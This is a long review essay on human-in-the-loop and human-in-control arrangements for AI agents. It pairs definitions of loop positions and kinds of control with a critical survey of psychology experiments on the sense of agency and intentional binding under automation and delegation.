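# Human-in-the-loop and human-in-control: does handing tasks to AI preserve or weaken a person's sense of control?

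## What it means to be in the loop, in control, and to feel in control

"Human-in-the-loop" and "human-in-control" describe the part a person keeps when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does work the person would otherwise do. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the AI's action or output passes through a person before it takes effect, as when a clerk has to release each payment that a program has prepared. "Human-in-control" is a newer term, and people use it for both the right to decide and the feeling of being in control. Both terms now apply to ordinary office work because companies sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each one. People with an agent can do a task themselves, approve what the agent proposes, or hand the task over and judge the result. Under which of these arrangements do people feel in control, and why?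 The question is difficult partly because "control" covers several things, and a person can have one without the others.

A person's control over her own tasks is also different from society's control over AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that executives at Meta and OpenAI were speaking out against any such handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He also said the report had blurred the difference between AI that governs a society and AI that completes one task from beginning to end, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

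### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system observes a situation, decides and acts. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the three usual positions a person can have in relation to it. A human in the loop must approve every action, and the pace is slow enough for them to evaluate each recommendation. A human on the loop receives status updates and guides the system while it acts on its own. A human out of the loop may give some initial guidance, but the system then observes and acts independently.

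Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that being "in the loop" differs in kind from being "on the loop". Their definitions amount to a simple test of whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it wouldn't, the person is in the loop, and they call such a person a gate. If it would, but the person could prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop, and they call that a switch. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on an established scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. The two screens might differ only by a countdown, but if the person leaves the room, the process stops at level five and continues at level six.

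Baum and Laux distinguish three modes of control for a person on the loop, based on when the person acts. Synchronous control means watching live, with a chance to step in before an output takes effect. Asynchronous control means reviewing logs afterwards and changing what the system does next. Anticipatory control means setting limits beforehand and revising them based on experience. One person can hold several positions at once. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes and chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to correct, though the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

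Writers use "human in the loop" to mean different things. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a human in the loop has constant physical control, like the driver of an ordinary car. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), the human keeps the main authority to decide but may leave much of the work to the machine. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), the AI instead makes most routine decisions and people handle the exceptions, while "AI-in-the-loop" means systems that only advise a human decision-maker. Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) uses that phrase to object to "human in the loop", which it says suggests a technology that hardly needs anyone. The technology companies in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* apply "human in the loop" to prompting a chatbot, entering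 payment details when an agent reaches the checkout, and checking finished work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace some of this confusion to the idea's history in three fields. In aviation, the person in the loop prevents harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, they authorise grave actions, and in machine learning, their responses help to train the system. The user of an AI agent now has all three jobs while also trying to complete a task. Baum and Laux's gate has an advantage over the competing senses because anyone can check whether it applies.

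Even when a person's position is clear, what they can accomplish may not be. The practical question, posed in the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, is what the person can see, decide or change. Someone who approves a high-level plan, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, cannot catch an error in the details of its execution. The plan "send the client the invoice" may be right but the address wrong. Sometimes the person has no power at all. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of an external advisory group that could not alter how England's exams regulator, Ofqual, applied its algorithm for standardising school grades in 2020. For such reasons, Baum and Laux keep the term "human oversight" for people who are on the loop and also have the preparation and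 the means to intervene. A person who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing the decisions.

### Two uses of "human-in-control"

Management researchers take the term "human-in-control" from Afiouni and Pinsonneault's *Ripples of Change* (2022), which defines it as "one's perception of their ability to deliver desired work outcomes" in a job that involves AI. This belief about results extends to the parts of the job that the worker no longer does. Afiouni and Pinsonneault wanted such a concept because workers stay accountable, sometimes legally, for work that an AI has partly done. Accountability increases the need for control just when delegation (giving the AI a task or part of one) disturbs the perception of having it. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, distinguishes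 this personal control from control over the task itself, which the worker and the AI divide between them.

Elsewhere the term refers to rights. An undated company guide, *What is Human in Control?*, describes an operating model in which agents do the work while a human keeps the authority to approve, redirect or stop any action at any time. The guide advertises the company's services, so it shows how the term is used but is weak evidence for anything else. A person can be in control in one sense of the term and not in the other. For example, a manager with full authority to stop an agent may still feel helpless, while an assistant without that authority may be quite sure that the work will come out as she wants.

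### Four kinds of control

*Direct task control* means carrying out the steps of a task oneself. A warehouse worker who follows instructions from a headset has it because she picks the items herself, but she is not allowed to refuse an item or change the order. If the stock list is wrong, she cannot get the right parcel to the customer, and she may well feel that she controls nothing.

*Decision authority* is the right to choose, approve, change or stop, whoever carries out the steps. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who approves the final decision from a shortlist that an AI has drawn up. The recruiter can turn down anyone on the list, but cannot hire the best applicant if the AI has left that applicant off it. If the recruiter knows this, they have decision authority without doing the work, controlling the result or feeling in control. Real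 cases are harder to interpret. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 began using a program called HART to rate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers kept the final say and frequently followed the rating. They may have lost influence over the result, or they may have looked at the case and agreed. Telling which is true would require knowing what officers did when the rating was wrong.

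*Outcome control* is the actual ability to bring about the result one wants, by any means. It comes in degrees. Chiou and Lee argue in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that complete control is unattainable in open-world environments, where nobody can foresee every situation. An example of outcome control alone has to be slightly odd. Suppose a director always acts on the passing remarks of a junior colleague, who has never noticed. The colleague does none of the work, has no right to decide and does not feel in control, yet she gets the results she wants.

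*Sense of control* is a person's experience or belief of being in control, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a passenger who presses an unwired "close door" button in a lift feels in control when the doors close, even though a timer closes them. One component of the sense of control is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an event through one's own action.

### One inbox, three arrangements

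Suppose a person handles client email for a small firm. On an ordinary day she receives sixty messages, mostly about delivery dates and refunds, with an occasional complaint. In arrangement A, she writes every reply. In arrangement B, an AI drafts the replies and she approves each one before it goes out. In arrangement C, the AI sends replies by itself within rules she has set, such as no refund above a certain sum and no reply to a client who has mentioned a lawyer. She can inspect what it does and stop it.

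| | A: she writes | B: AI drafts, she approves | C: AI sends within her rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct task control | Over the whole task | Only where she rewrites a draft | None, unless she steps in |
| Decision authority | Over each message | Over each message | Over the rules, and over any message she stops in time |
| Outcome control depends on | Her time and skill | The drafts and her checking | The AI, her rules and her inspection |

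In B, messages need her approval, and how much control that gives her depends on the software. If she can edit, she can take the task back one message at a time. If she can only accept or reject, she has an approval-only role and can veto the wording but not change it. In both versions the result depends on her noticing faults, and a message can read smoothly even when it promises a delivery date that the warehouse cannot meet. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to them.

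In C she is a switch. Her rules are anticipatory control, and checking the sent folder on Friday is asynchronous control. She has synchronous control only while she is watching and a reply has not yet been sent, because a stop command cannot recall a sent email. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who reviewed a system periodically, predicts that overseeing agents in less critical tasks like these will become more common.

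Outcome control does not necessarily fall from A to C. If sixty messages are more than she can answer well, some clients who would get a correct reply within minutes in C will have to wait in A. But if the AI misreads every tenth complaint, C may be the worst of the three. If "human-in-control" means holding final decision rights, she is in control in all three arrangements, provided that the stop in C works in time. We cannot tell from the description whether she is in control in Afiouni and Pinsonneault's sense of the term, so we would have to ask her.

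### Two rival answers

She might say that people feel in control only of what they do or decide themselves. On this account, the feeling comes from acting or choosing and then seeing the result follow, so a good result alone doesn't produce it. In arrangement C, for example, a client thanks her for a thoughtful reply, and she has to open the sent folder to find out what the client means. Her accountability makes this worse, since she has to answer for sentences she never read. The do-or-decide answer also fits the studies cited in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, which found that people generally prefer more human involvement in decisions. That support is indirect, because people may want a human involved for fairness or safety, regardless of how it affects their own feeling of control.

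The rival answer is that people feel in control when they reliably get what they want, whoever does the work. Few people feel that they have lost control of their laundry because a machine washes it. On this account, the feeling weakens when people can't secure a result, which can happen in arrangement A, at six in the evening, with twenty clients still waiting. Handing the task over could then preserve the feeling or even increase it. Afiouni and Pinsonneault propose that a worker can reach a sense of control by "savoring" delegation to an AI that she trusts, meaning one she expects to do the task well. They also count it as a disruption when a workplace keeps people from delegating to AI when they want to, which would be hard to explain if doing the work oneself sustained the feeling. Their model is theoretical, so it shows that this answer is coherent, but experiments must settle whether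 it is true.

The two answers make different, testable predictions about the email handler. If clients get equally good replies in A and C, the do-or-decide answer predicts that she feels less in control in C, and the results answer predicts no difference. If the AI in C then becomes more reliable, her feeling of control should rise according to the results answer and stay roughly the same according to the do-or-decide answer. Arrangement B is harder to place. It should feel nearly like A if approving a draft counts as deciding, but like C with more work if approving sixty drafts a day is mere clicking. The rules in C are decisions too, so a defender of the do-or-decide answer has to say whether a rule the handler wrote on Monday still gives her any feeling of control over a message that goes out on Thursday.

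## Sense of agency: do people feel they caused what a machine did for them?

According to the do-or-decide answer, people feel in control of an event when they feel that they caused it. Psychologists have studied this feeling, called the sense of agency, for more than twenty years, and some have handed part of the participant's task to a machine or another person. The tasks are simple, such as pressing a key and hearing a beep or watching a shape move across a screen. This lets experimenters remove the choice but keep the key press, or remove both, which is difficult to do with an everyday task like managing email.

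### The feeling, the judgement and how researchers measure them

The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective experience of having caused something. The email handler has it when she types a reply and presses "send". People mostly notice this feeling when it fails, for instance when a cursor lags behind the mouse. A judgement of agency is a considered answer to the question of whether one caused something. The handler makes one on Friday, when she opens the sent folder, reads a reply that the AI sent under her rules, and decides whether that was her doing. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, note that the feeling and the judgement seem to depend on different processes in the brain, so they need not agree.

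Researchers measure the judgement of agency by asking people for it, usually on a scale from "I did not cause this" to "I caused this". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. People may also answer as they think they should. The feeling of agency is harder to measure, because participants have already begun to reflect by the time they answer a question about it.

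Most researchers therefore look for an indirect sign of the feeling. The usual one is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard and two colleagues reported in 2002: people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. When a magnetic pulse to the brain moved the person's finger instead, the movement and its effect seemed further apart than they were, according to *Mine is Earlier than Yours*. In the original method, participants watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In a quicker method, interval estimation, they estimate the gap in milliseconds or hold down a key for as long as it seemed to last.

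Suppose a participant presses a key, hears a beep 500 ms later, and estimates the gap at 458 ms. Her error is 458 − 500 = −42 ms, and a researcher would read the negative error as binding. But a single estimate is weak evidence, because people are poor at judging fractions of a second. The same participant might estimate a 500 ms gap between two beeps she did not cause at 450 ms, in which case pressing the key did not shorten her estimate. If she estimates that gap at 540 ms, the key press seems to have shortened her estimate by 82 ms. Researchers therefore collect many estimates, and the better experiments compare them with estimates of a gap that the participant only observed.

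### From deciding to watching

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) moved work from person to machine one step at a time. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated plane on a set route. When another aircraft got in the way, the computer marked it with a red circle. The participant or the computer then had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and apply it with a button. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict, and the participant estimated the time between the button press and the message.

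| Automation level | Chooses the heading | Enters the heading | Puts it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each set of nine, they rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. From level 1 to level 4, judged intervals lengthened and causal ratings fell at every step. Berberian and colleagues read the lengthening intervals as a gradual loss of agency. Within each person, the correlation between the two measures averaged −0.84. This is less impressive than it looks, because each person supplied only four pairs of values, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly over four points.

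For the email handler, the decline from level 1 to level 3 matters most. At all three levels participants pressed the same button and judged the same gap, so the difference must come from what they had or hadn't done beforehand. Someone at level 3 is much like the handler in arrangement B if she approves drafts without reading them, because the computer has prepared everything and nothing happens until she presses. By both measures, participants at level 3 had less sense of agency than when they chose the heading themselves and more than when they only watched. The comparison with watching is less well controlled, because at level 4 nobody pressed anything and participants timed the gap from the light and sound. Level 3 also only partly resembles approval, since participants had a command to engage but no proposal to consider and perhaps reject.

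Automation made no significant difference to the judged intervals at the shortest delay, 750 ms, so the whole effect came from the two longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that each task has its own window of delays within which binding occurs, much as rats learn best to avoid a food when illness follows after the time digestion normally takes, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that the effect grows with the length of the delay. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found such growth in a much larger group, and an experiment with thirteen people and three estimates per delay at each level of automation could easily miss a small effect at 750 ms.

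Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, list several later studies in which automation also lowered the sense of agency, and others which suggest that it can raise it.

### Giving the order

At level 3, Berberian's participants still pressed the button that turned the aircraft, whereas a person who instructs an AI agent leaves even that last step to the agent. Psychologists tested this kind of delegation between people before anyone tested it with computers.

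Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, sat two people side by side as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked, a tone sounded shortly afterwards, and the follower pressed a key on hearing it. Leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the gap between the leader's press and the tone. They also gave shorter estimates for the gap between the tone and the follower's press, as if they had caused the follower's movement. In a second experiment, the follower's press set off a second tone, and leaders' and followers' estimates of the gap between that press and that tone did not differ.

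The leaders may have felt some agency over the follower's action, but they showed no sign of feeling it over the tone that the action produced. Pfister and colleagues could not say why. The leaders knew that the follower had caused this last tone, but it also came late, after several other events, and either fact could explain the result. The evidence for the earlier part of the sequence is also weak, because most of the differences there only just reached significance on one-tailed tests.

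Pfister's leaders could decide only when to start. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) gave the person in charge a real choice. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The agent could press one key to earn €0.05 by giving the victim a painful electric shock, or another to spare her. Both keys were followed by a tone. In one condition, the agent chose while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose and told the agent which key to press.

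Commanders judged the gap between the agent's key press and the tone to be about as long when they gave the order (477 ms on average) as when they only watched (475 ms). If giving an order felt like acting, the gap should have seemed shorter to them when they gave it, an effect called binding. Agents judged the gap to be 437 ms on average when they chose for themselves and 487 ms when they obeyed, so their binding weakened under orders, but commanders gained none. Responsibility ratings followed a different pattern. Participants rated their responsibility at 81.5% on average as commanders, not reliably below the 89% they gave themselves as free agents, and at 41% when they had followed orders.

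These commanders had only spoken, so perhaps they lacked a bodily action for the tone to bind to. In a second experiment, Caspar and colleagues had commanders send each order by pressing a key and estimate the time between their own press and the tone. These estimates did not differ reliably across conditions in which the agent had to obey, could refuse, or saw an order that matched the commander's choice only by chance. The commanders' responsibility ratings were 90% when the agent had to obey, 64% when chance picked the order and 42% when the agent could refuse.

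Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders report responsibility because they know they should feel it. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the ratings closely followed how much influence the commanders had. They must have worked out their influence from what they knew of the rules.

A later experiment, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), had participants order either a human or a mechanical device to press a button that delivered a shock. Binding was about the same whether participants decided on the order themselves or passed on the experimenter's. When they decided, it made no difference whether a human or the device carried out the order. These results cast some doubt on the view that deciding is enough to produce the feeling of agency.

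### Instructing a computer

Didion and colleagues adapted Pfister's chain of events for a person and a computer in two online experiments. The first closely followed the original and analysed data from 35 people. A participant pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants pressed an arrow key and the computer followed the direction they chose. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random.

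Participants showed binding only for their own beep. When they estimated the gap before the voice, their average error did not differ from zero, and they overestimated the gap between the voice and the movement. Specific instructions produced no more binding than general ones. Didion and colleagues were concerned that the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and that participants had no reason to care where the square went.

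Didion and colleagues changed both things in the second experiment and analysed data from 47 people. The computer now responded directly to the key press by saying "left" or "right", and a ghost-like game character moved that way, either winning or losing ten points. The average error for the gap between the key press and the voice was −41.9 ms, which they interpreted as binding. The average error for the gap between the voice and the character's movement was about +31 ms, not significantly different from zero. Again, it made no difference whether the instruction was specific.

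Participants also occasionally rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character to move in the last round. Those who had chosen the direction mostly answered that they had caused the movement, even though the computer had carried it out. Those who had pressed the space bar, and so had not chosen the direction, mostly answered that they had not caused it, even when the character happened to win points.

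The ratings are easier to interpret than the intervals. Didion and colleagues did not analyse raw errors. People underestimate long gaps more than short ones, so the researchers first calculated the error to expect for a gap of each length and then analysed what was left over. Leftovers of this kind average about zero across all the trials, which means that if one gap comes out below zero, another has to come out above it. The experiments also had no condition in which participants merely watched. What the second experiment establishes is a difference of about 74 ms between the two gaps, and that is weaker than showing binding in one and none in the other. (In the first experiment, at least, the raw errors gave a similar pattern.)

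Even the ratings need care, because participants in the general condition did not really give a general instruction. When the email handler tells an AI to "deal with the refunds", she leaves out the details but conveys a purpose. Participants in the experiment only pressed the space bar, which conveyed no purpose and triggered a random choice. The condition therefore removed the participant's choice as well as the detail of her instruction, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The computer was also a simple program that repeated a direction aloud, so it never had to interpret an instruction and could not carry one out in a way the participant would not have chosen.

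Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility should build in moments of "friction" that make users stop and think about what they have started. The gap between feelings and judgements makes this proposal reasonable, but neither experiment included such a moment, so we don't know whether one would change anyone's judgement.

### A partner who might step in

In all of these experiments, the machine or the other person had a fixed role. An AI assistant in an inbox is often more like a colleague who might deal with a message before you do. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) studied a similar situation in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if they waited until it turned red. Sometimes they worked alone and sometimes with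 "Bobby", a smiling avatar they were free to rely on. Bobby was in fact a program set to step in on 30% of the trials. In a baseline condition, participants only watched the circle stop.

After each trial, participants held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between the tone that sounded when the circle stopped and the change in the circle's colour. They then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues analysed only trials in which participants had stopped the circle themselves, so any difference between working alone and with Bobby came from what Bobby might have done. In the table, a lower ratio of reproduced to actual time means stronger binding.

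| | Reproduced time ÷ actual time | Rating of control |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (123 people): watching | 1.10 | 32 |
| Experiment 1: alone | 0.98 | 69 |
| Experiment 1: with Bobby | 0.91 | 63 |
| Experiment 2 (102 people): alone | 0.89 | 72 |
| Experiment 2: Bobby watches but cannot act | 0.87 | 70 |
| Experiment 2: with Bobby | 0.84 | 62 |

When Bobby could also act, people reported less control but showed stronger binding. Le and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the effort of guessing what Bobby will do and to a sense of shared responsibility. They attribute the stronger binding to choice, because participants who could leave the circle to Bobby chose to act when they stopped it themselves.

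The fall in ratings is small but very well supported across both experiments. The rise in binding is only weakly supported, and in the second experiment binding with an active Bobby did not differ reliably from binding with a Bobby who only watched. Another possible explanation is that company of any kind may strengthen binding a little. In *Temporal binding is enhanced in social contexts*, Vogel, Jording and colleagues (2021) found more binding when an action produced a personal event than when it produced a physical effect.

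If the lower ratings carry over to office work, the email handler might feel less in control even of the replies she writes herself, just because the AI could have written them. This may depend on what she thinks the AI is. In the experiments in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, participants rated their control lower with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. But Le and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot lowered the ratings and a mechanical pump did not.

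Binding also seems to vary with the partner. In *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with a human, a humanoid robot or a bare servomotor, and their implicit sense of agency declined sharply with the servomotor. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues found that people could show binding for the actions of a toy robot they were only watching, provided they saw it as a social actor. An AI that writes fluent emails is easier to see as a social actor than a simple device such as a pump, but none of these experiments included such an AI.

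### What does binding measure?

If both measures tracked a single feeling of agency, one should not rise while the other falls. Either people have two kinds of experience that can change in opposite directions, as Le and colleagues believe, or binding measures something other than agency.

Dewey and Knoblich tested how well the measures agree. Their 78 participants pressed keys that produced tones, reproduced the delay between press and tone, and rated how confident they were that they had caused the tones. The researchers also measured sensory attenuation, the tendency to hear a tone as quieter when one has caused it. Binding was a fairly stable trait, as people who showed strong binding at one delay tended to show it at the others (correlations of 0.41 to 0.72). But it was almost unrelated to their ratings (0.08 to 0.17) and had no significant correlation with sensory attenuation across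 the group.

This does not contradict Berberian's −0.84, because the two studies made different comparisons. Berberian and colleagues compared each person's responses across four levels of automation, while Dewey and Knoblich compared different people on a task in which everyone had plainly caused the tones. Two measures can both change with automation without reflecting the same underlying process. A particular worker's time estimates would reveal little about whether she feels in control.

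A deeper objection is that binding may need a cause but not an intention. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* (Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments in which binding appeared whenever one event caused another, even when the researchers controlled for intention. Le and colleagues cite a study that found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, which is hard to reconcile with Haggard's original reversal. They also cite another study with contrary findings. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (Desantis, Hughes and Waszak, 2012) found that predicting which effect an action would produce did not change the binding of that effect. This counts against the common theory that binding arises when an action's result matches the brain's prediction.

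Kirsch and Kunde (2022), in *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, go further and explain binding without reference to agency. The brain often has two sources of information about one thing and takes a weighted average of them. If an apple looks 45 mm wide and feels 50 mm wide, and the person trusts sight and touch equally, it will seem 47.5 mm wide. The less a person takes the two signals to belong together, the less each signal shifts how the other is perceived. On this account, a felt key press and the tone that follows seem closer together in time because the brain combines their timing in the same way.

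This would explain much of what the delegation experiments found. In Didion's second experiment, binding appeared in the interval that began with the participant's own key press, but not in the interval between a voice and a movement on a screen, which involved no bodily signal. In Caspar's first experiment, the commanders timed a key press that someone else made. In both cases, binding could be missing because the participant's body had no part in the interval, regardless of how she felt about having given the order.

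Berberian's first three levels are harder to explain this way, because the same button press started the interval in all three. Kirsch and Kunde could reply that people connect the press less closely with the outcome when the computer has done everything else. If so, binding does reflect how far a person thinks her own action led to the result, which is at least close to what researchers wanted to measure.

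Defenders of the measure reply that intention adds something beyond causality, and that a good control condition can isolate it. Le and colleagues included such a condition, but Didion and colleagues did not, and Berberian's fully automatic level was a poor substitute. Their interval results are therefore suggestive evidence of how closely people connect an action with a later event, but they don't directly measure how much control people feel.

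### Causing a result and being able to count on it

In these experiments, deciding what to do contributes a lot to people's considered judgement that they caused an outcome, even if a computer or another person does the rest. But it seems to add little to the feeling of having caused the outcome unless they also carry out the action. The email handler might therefore accept, if asked, that a refund the AI sent under one of her specific rules was her doing, even though it didn't feel that way at the time. This extrapolates a long way from the experiments, in which effects followed within seconds and no participant set a rule that took effect days later.

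The rival answer, that people feel in control when they reliably get what they want, has hardly been tested. Berberian and Didion asked participants whether they had caused something, which is a different question. A person who takes a taxi to the airport would say that the driver got her there, but she may still have felt quite sure of catching her flight. Le and colleagues did ask about control over the outcome, and the ratings fell when Bobby could help. But Bobby stepped in on fewer than a third of the trials, and participants could not know which, so they could not count on his help.

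Didion's game has a similar gap. Participants who chose the direction won points on 99% of trials, while those who pressed the space bar won or lost at random. The participants with a choice also had a reliable result, so either answer would predict that they'd feel more in control. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a third group whose character always goes to the points without their choosing anything, and would have to ask them both how confident they were of getting what they wanted and whether they had caused it.

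## When machine assistance strengthens the feeling of control

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people can report more control when a machine takes over part of their task, whereas people in most of the experiments described so far reported less. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. Each press of the left or right key turned the dot by ten degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 ms. Long delays make steering hard because people are likely to press again before they see the effect of their last press, and so turn too far. In half of the trials, a computer helped by ignoring any press that would have turned the dot away from the square when it was already heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction. After each trial, students rated how much control they felt they had over the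 dot, from 1 to 9.

Wen and colleagues had warned the students that the dot would sometimes respond late or not obey, but had not mentioned any help. In the assisted trials, the computer ignored about 42% of key presses, and only one student noticed. At delays of 400 and 700 ms, students reached the square sooner with help and rated their control higher. At 100 ms, help made no reliable difference to their speed or ratings.

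With assistance, the students had less direct task control, because many of their commands did nothing, but more outcome control, because the dot went where they wanted. At the longer delays, their ratings of control rose along with outcome control. But although assisted students did at least as well with a 400 ms delay as unassisted students did with a 100 ms delay, they rated their control lower, presumably because the dot was slower to respond.

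### Success as evidence of control

According to the comparator model, people feel in control when the result of an action matches the brain's prediction. If this match were the only source of the feeling, ignoring almost half of a person's commands should weaken it. Wen and colleagues propose that people also infer control from success. People who are in control usually reach their goals, so they take reaching a goal as a sign that they were in control.

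Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, isolated this inference more cleanly. Participants steered a dot that responded with a delay around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. The target's colour when the dot arrived decided whether the trial counted as a success or a failure, so success depended partly on luck and the steering felt almost identical either way. Participants still reported more control over the dot in successful trials, even though they learned the outcome only after they had finished steering.

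People may make this inference even when they know better. Pagliari and colleagues cite experiments by Metcalfe and Greene in which participants' judgements of agency followed their performance, although they knew that outside factors largely determined it. In one condition of the computer game used in the experiments, the program counted a catch when players had only come close to a falling letter.

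How much success counts seems to depend on what people attend to. Two years after the first dot experiment, Wen, Yamashita and Asama used nearly the same task, with delays from 0 to 480 ms, in *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency*. They analysed data from 16 participants, who reported after each trial whether the dot had responded late. Participants also rated how far their key presses had caused the dot to turn, and were told to give a lower rating whenever they noticed that some presses had not worked. Help brought the dot to the square sooner at every delay from 160 ms upwards. But this time participants gave lower ratings with help at four of the five shortest delays, and help made no difference to the ratings at the two longest.

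Wen and colleagues think that looking for delays drew participants' attention to single key presses and away from the goal. The instructions alone may explain the result, since participants were told to count a key press that did nothing as a loss of agency. Either way, "Was it under your control?" can mean "Did it follow my commands?" or "Did it end up where I wanted?", and help can change the answers to these two questions in opposite directions.

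Some researchers treat the feeling of control as a weighted average of such cues, with more reliable cues counting for more. Suppose a participant would rate the dot's response to her input at 6 without help and 5 with it, and its success at 4 without help and 7 with it. If she weights the two equally, her overall rating rises from 5 to 6 with help. If the dot's response counts for nine tenths, her rating falls from 5.8 to 5.2. The same help could therefore have raised ratings in one experiment and lowered them in the other. But the theory is hard to refute, because almost any result fits unless researchers can predict the weights beforehand.

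### How much help is too much?

While the dot experiments compared help with no help, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor on the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. For the first five seconds of each trial, they tracked the bar without seeing the cursor, so that they would not notice it moving unnaturally at the start. They then saw the cursor for 11.6 seconds if they kept moving the joystick.

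The percentage of automation was the share of the tracking error that the computer removed:

displayed error = (1 − automation) × participant's error

If a participant's joystick input alone would have put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre, she saw it 67 pixels away at 33% automation and 10 pixels away at 90%. With full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever she did. At negative levels, the computer made her tracking look worse, so at −33% she saw the cursor 133 pixels away. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had over the cursor and how well they had performed. The table compares their average ratings with those for manual control.

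| Automation | Control rating | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: −66% | Lower | Lower |
| Experiment 1: −33% | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Experiment 1: 33% | Higher | Higher |
| Experiment 1: 66% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Experiment 1: full | Lower | Higher |
| Experiment 2: 80%, 85% and 90% | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Experiment 2: 95% | Lower | Higher |
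| Experiment 2: full | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency increased with automation up to 90% and declined beyond that, but their comparisons support a weaker conclusion. The only level of automation that produced higher control ratings than manual control was 33%. Ratings at 66% did not differ reliably from those at 33% or from those for manual control, which suggests a plateau. The 90% level was the highest they tested at which ratings had not yet fallen reliably below manual control, rather than a peak, and with 30 people a small fall could easily have gone undetected. The two experiments also had different participants, so nobody rated both 33% and 90%.

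Participants at the 90% level moved the joystick throughout, just as they did under manual control, and the computer corrected the result, so the figure does not mean that the computer did 90% of the work. Ueda and colleagues suggest that "a little contribution" from the operator may be enough to maintain the sense of agency, but the participants' contribution was substantial when measured by effort.

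Full automation produced the best tracking and the highest performance ratings, but participants rated their control lower than they did under manual control. This counts against the simplest version of the results answer, that people feel most in control when they get exactly what they want. Ueda and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing gap between participants' hand movements and the cursor's. In a later analysis of the second experiment, they found that control ratings were lower when this gap was larger. People can take credit when the cursor follows the bar a little better than they expected, but perhaps they no longer can when it never misses.

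### Who did participants think was steering?

Ueda and colleagues did not tell participants that a computer was moving the cursor. A participant who saw it stay close to the centre had good reason to think that she was tracking well. Her higher rating at 33% may simply reflect a mistake about who was acting, and ratings may have fallen at 95% because people began to suspect that the cursor was moving by itself. The same objection applies to Wen's first experiment. If this objection is right, we can learn little from these results about people who knowingly hand work to an AI.

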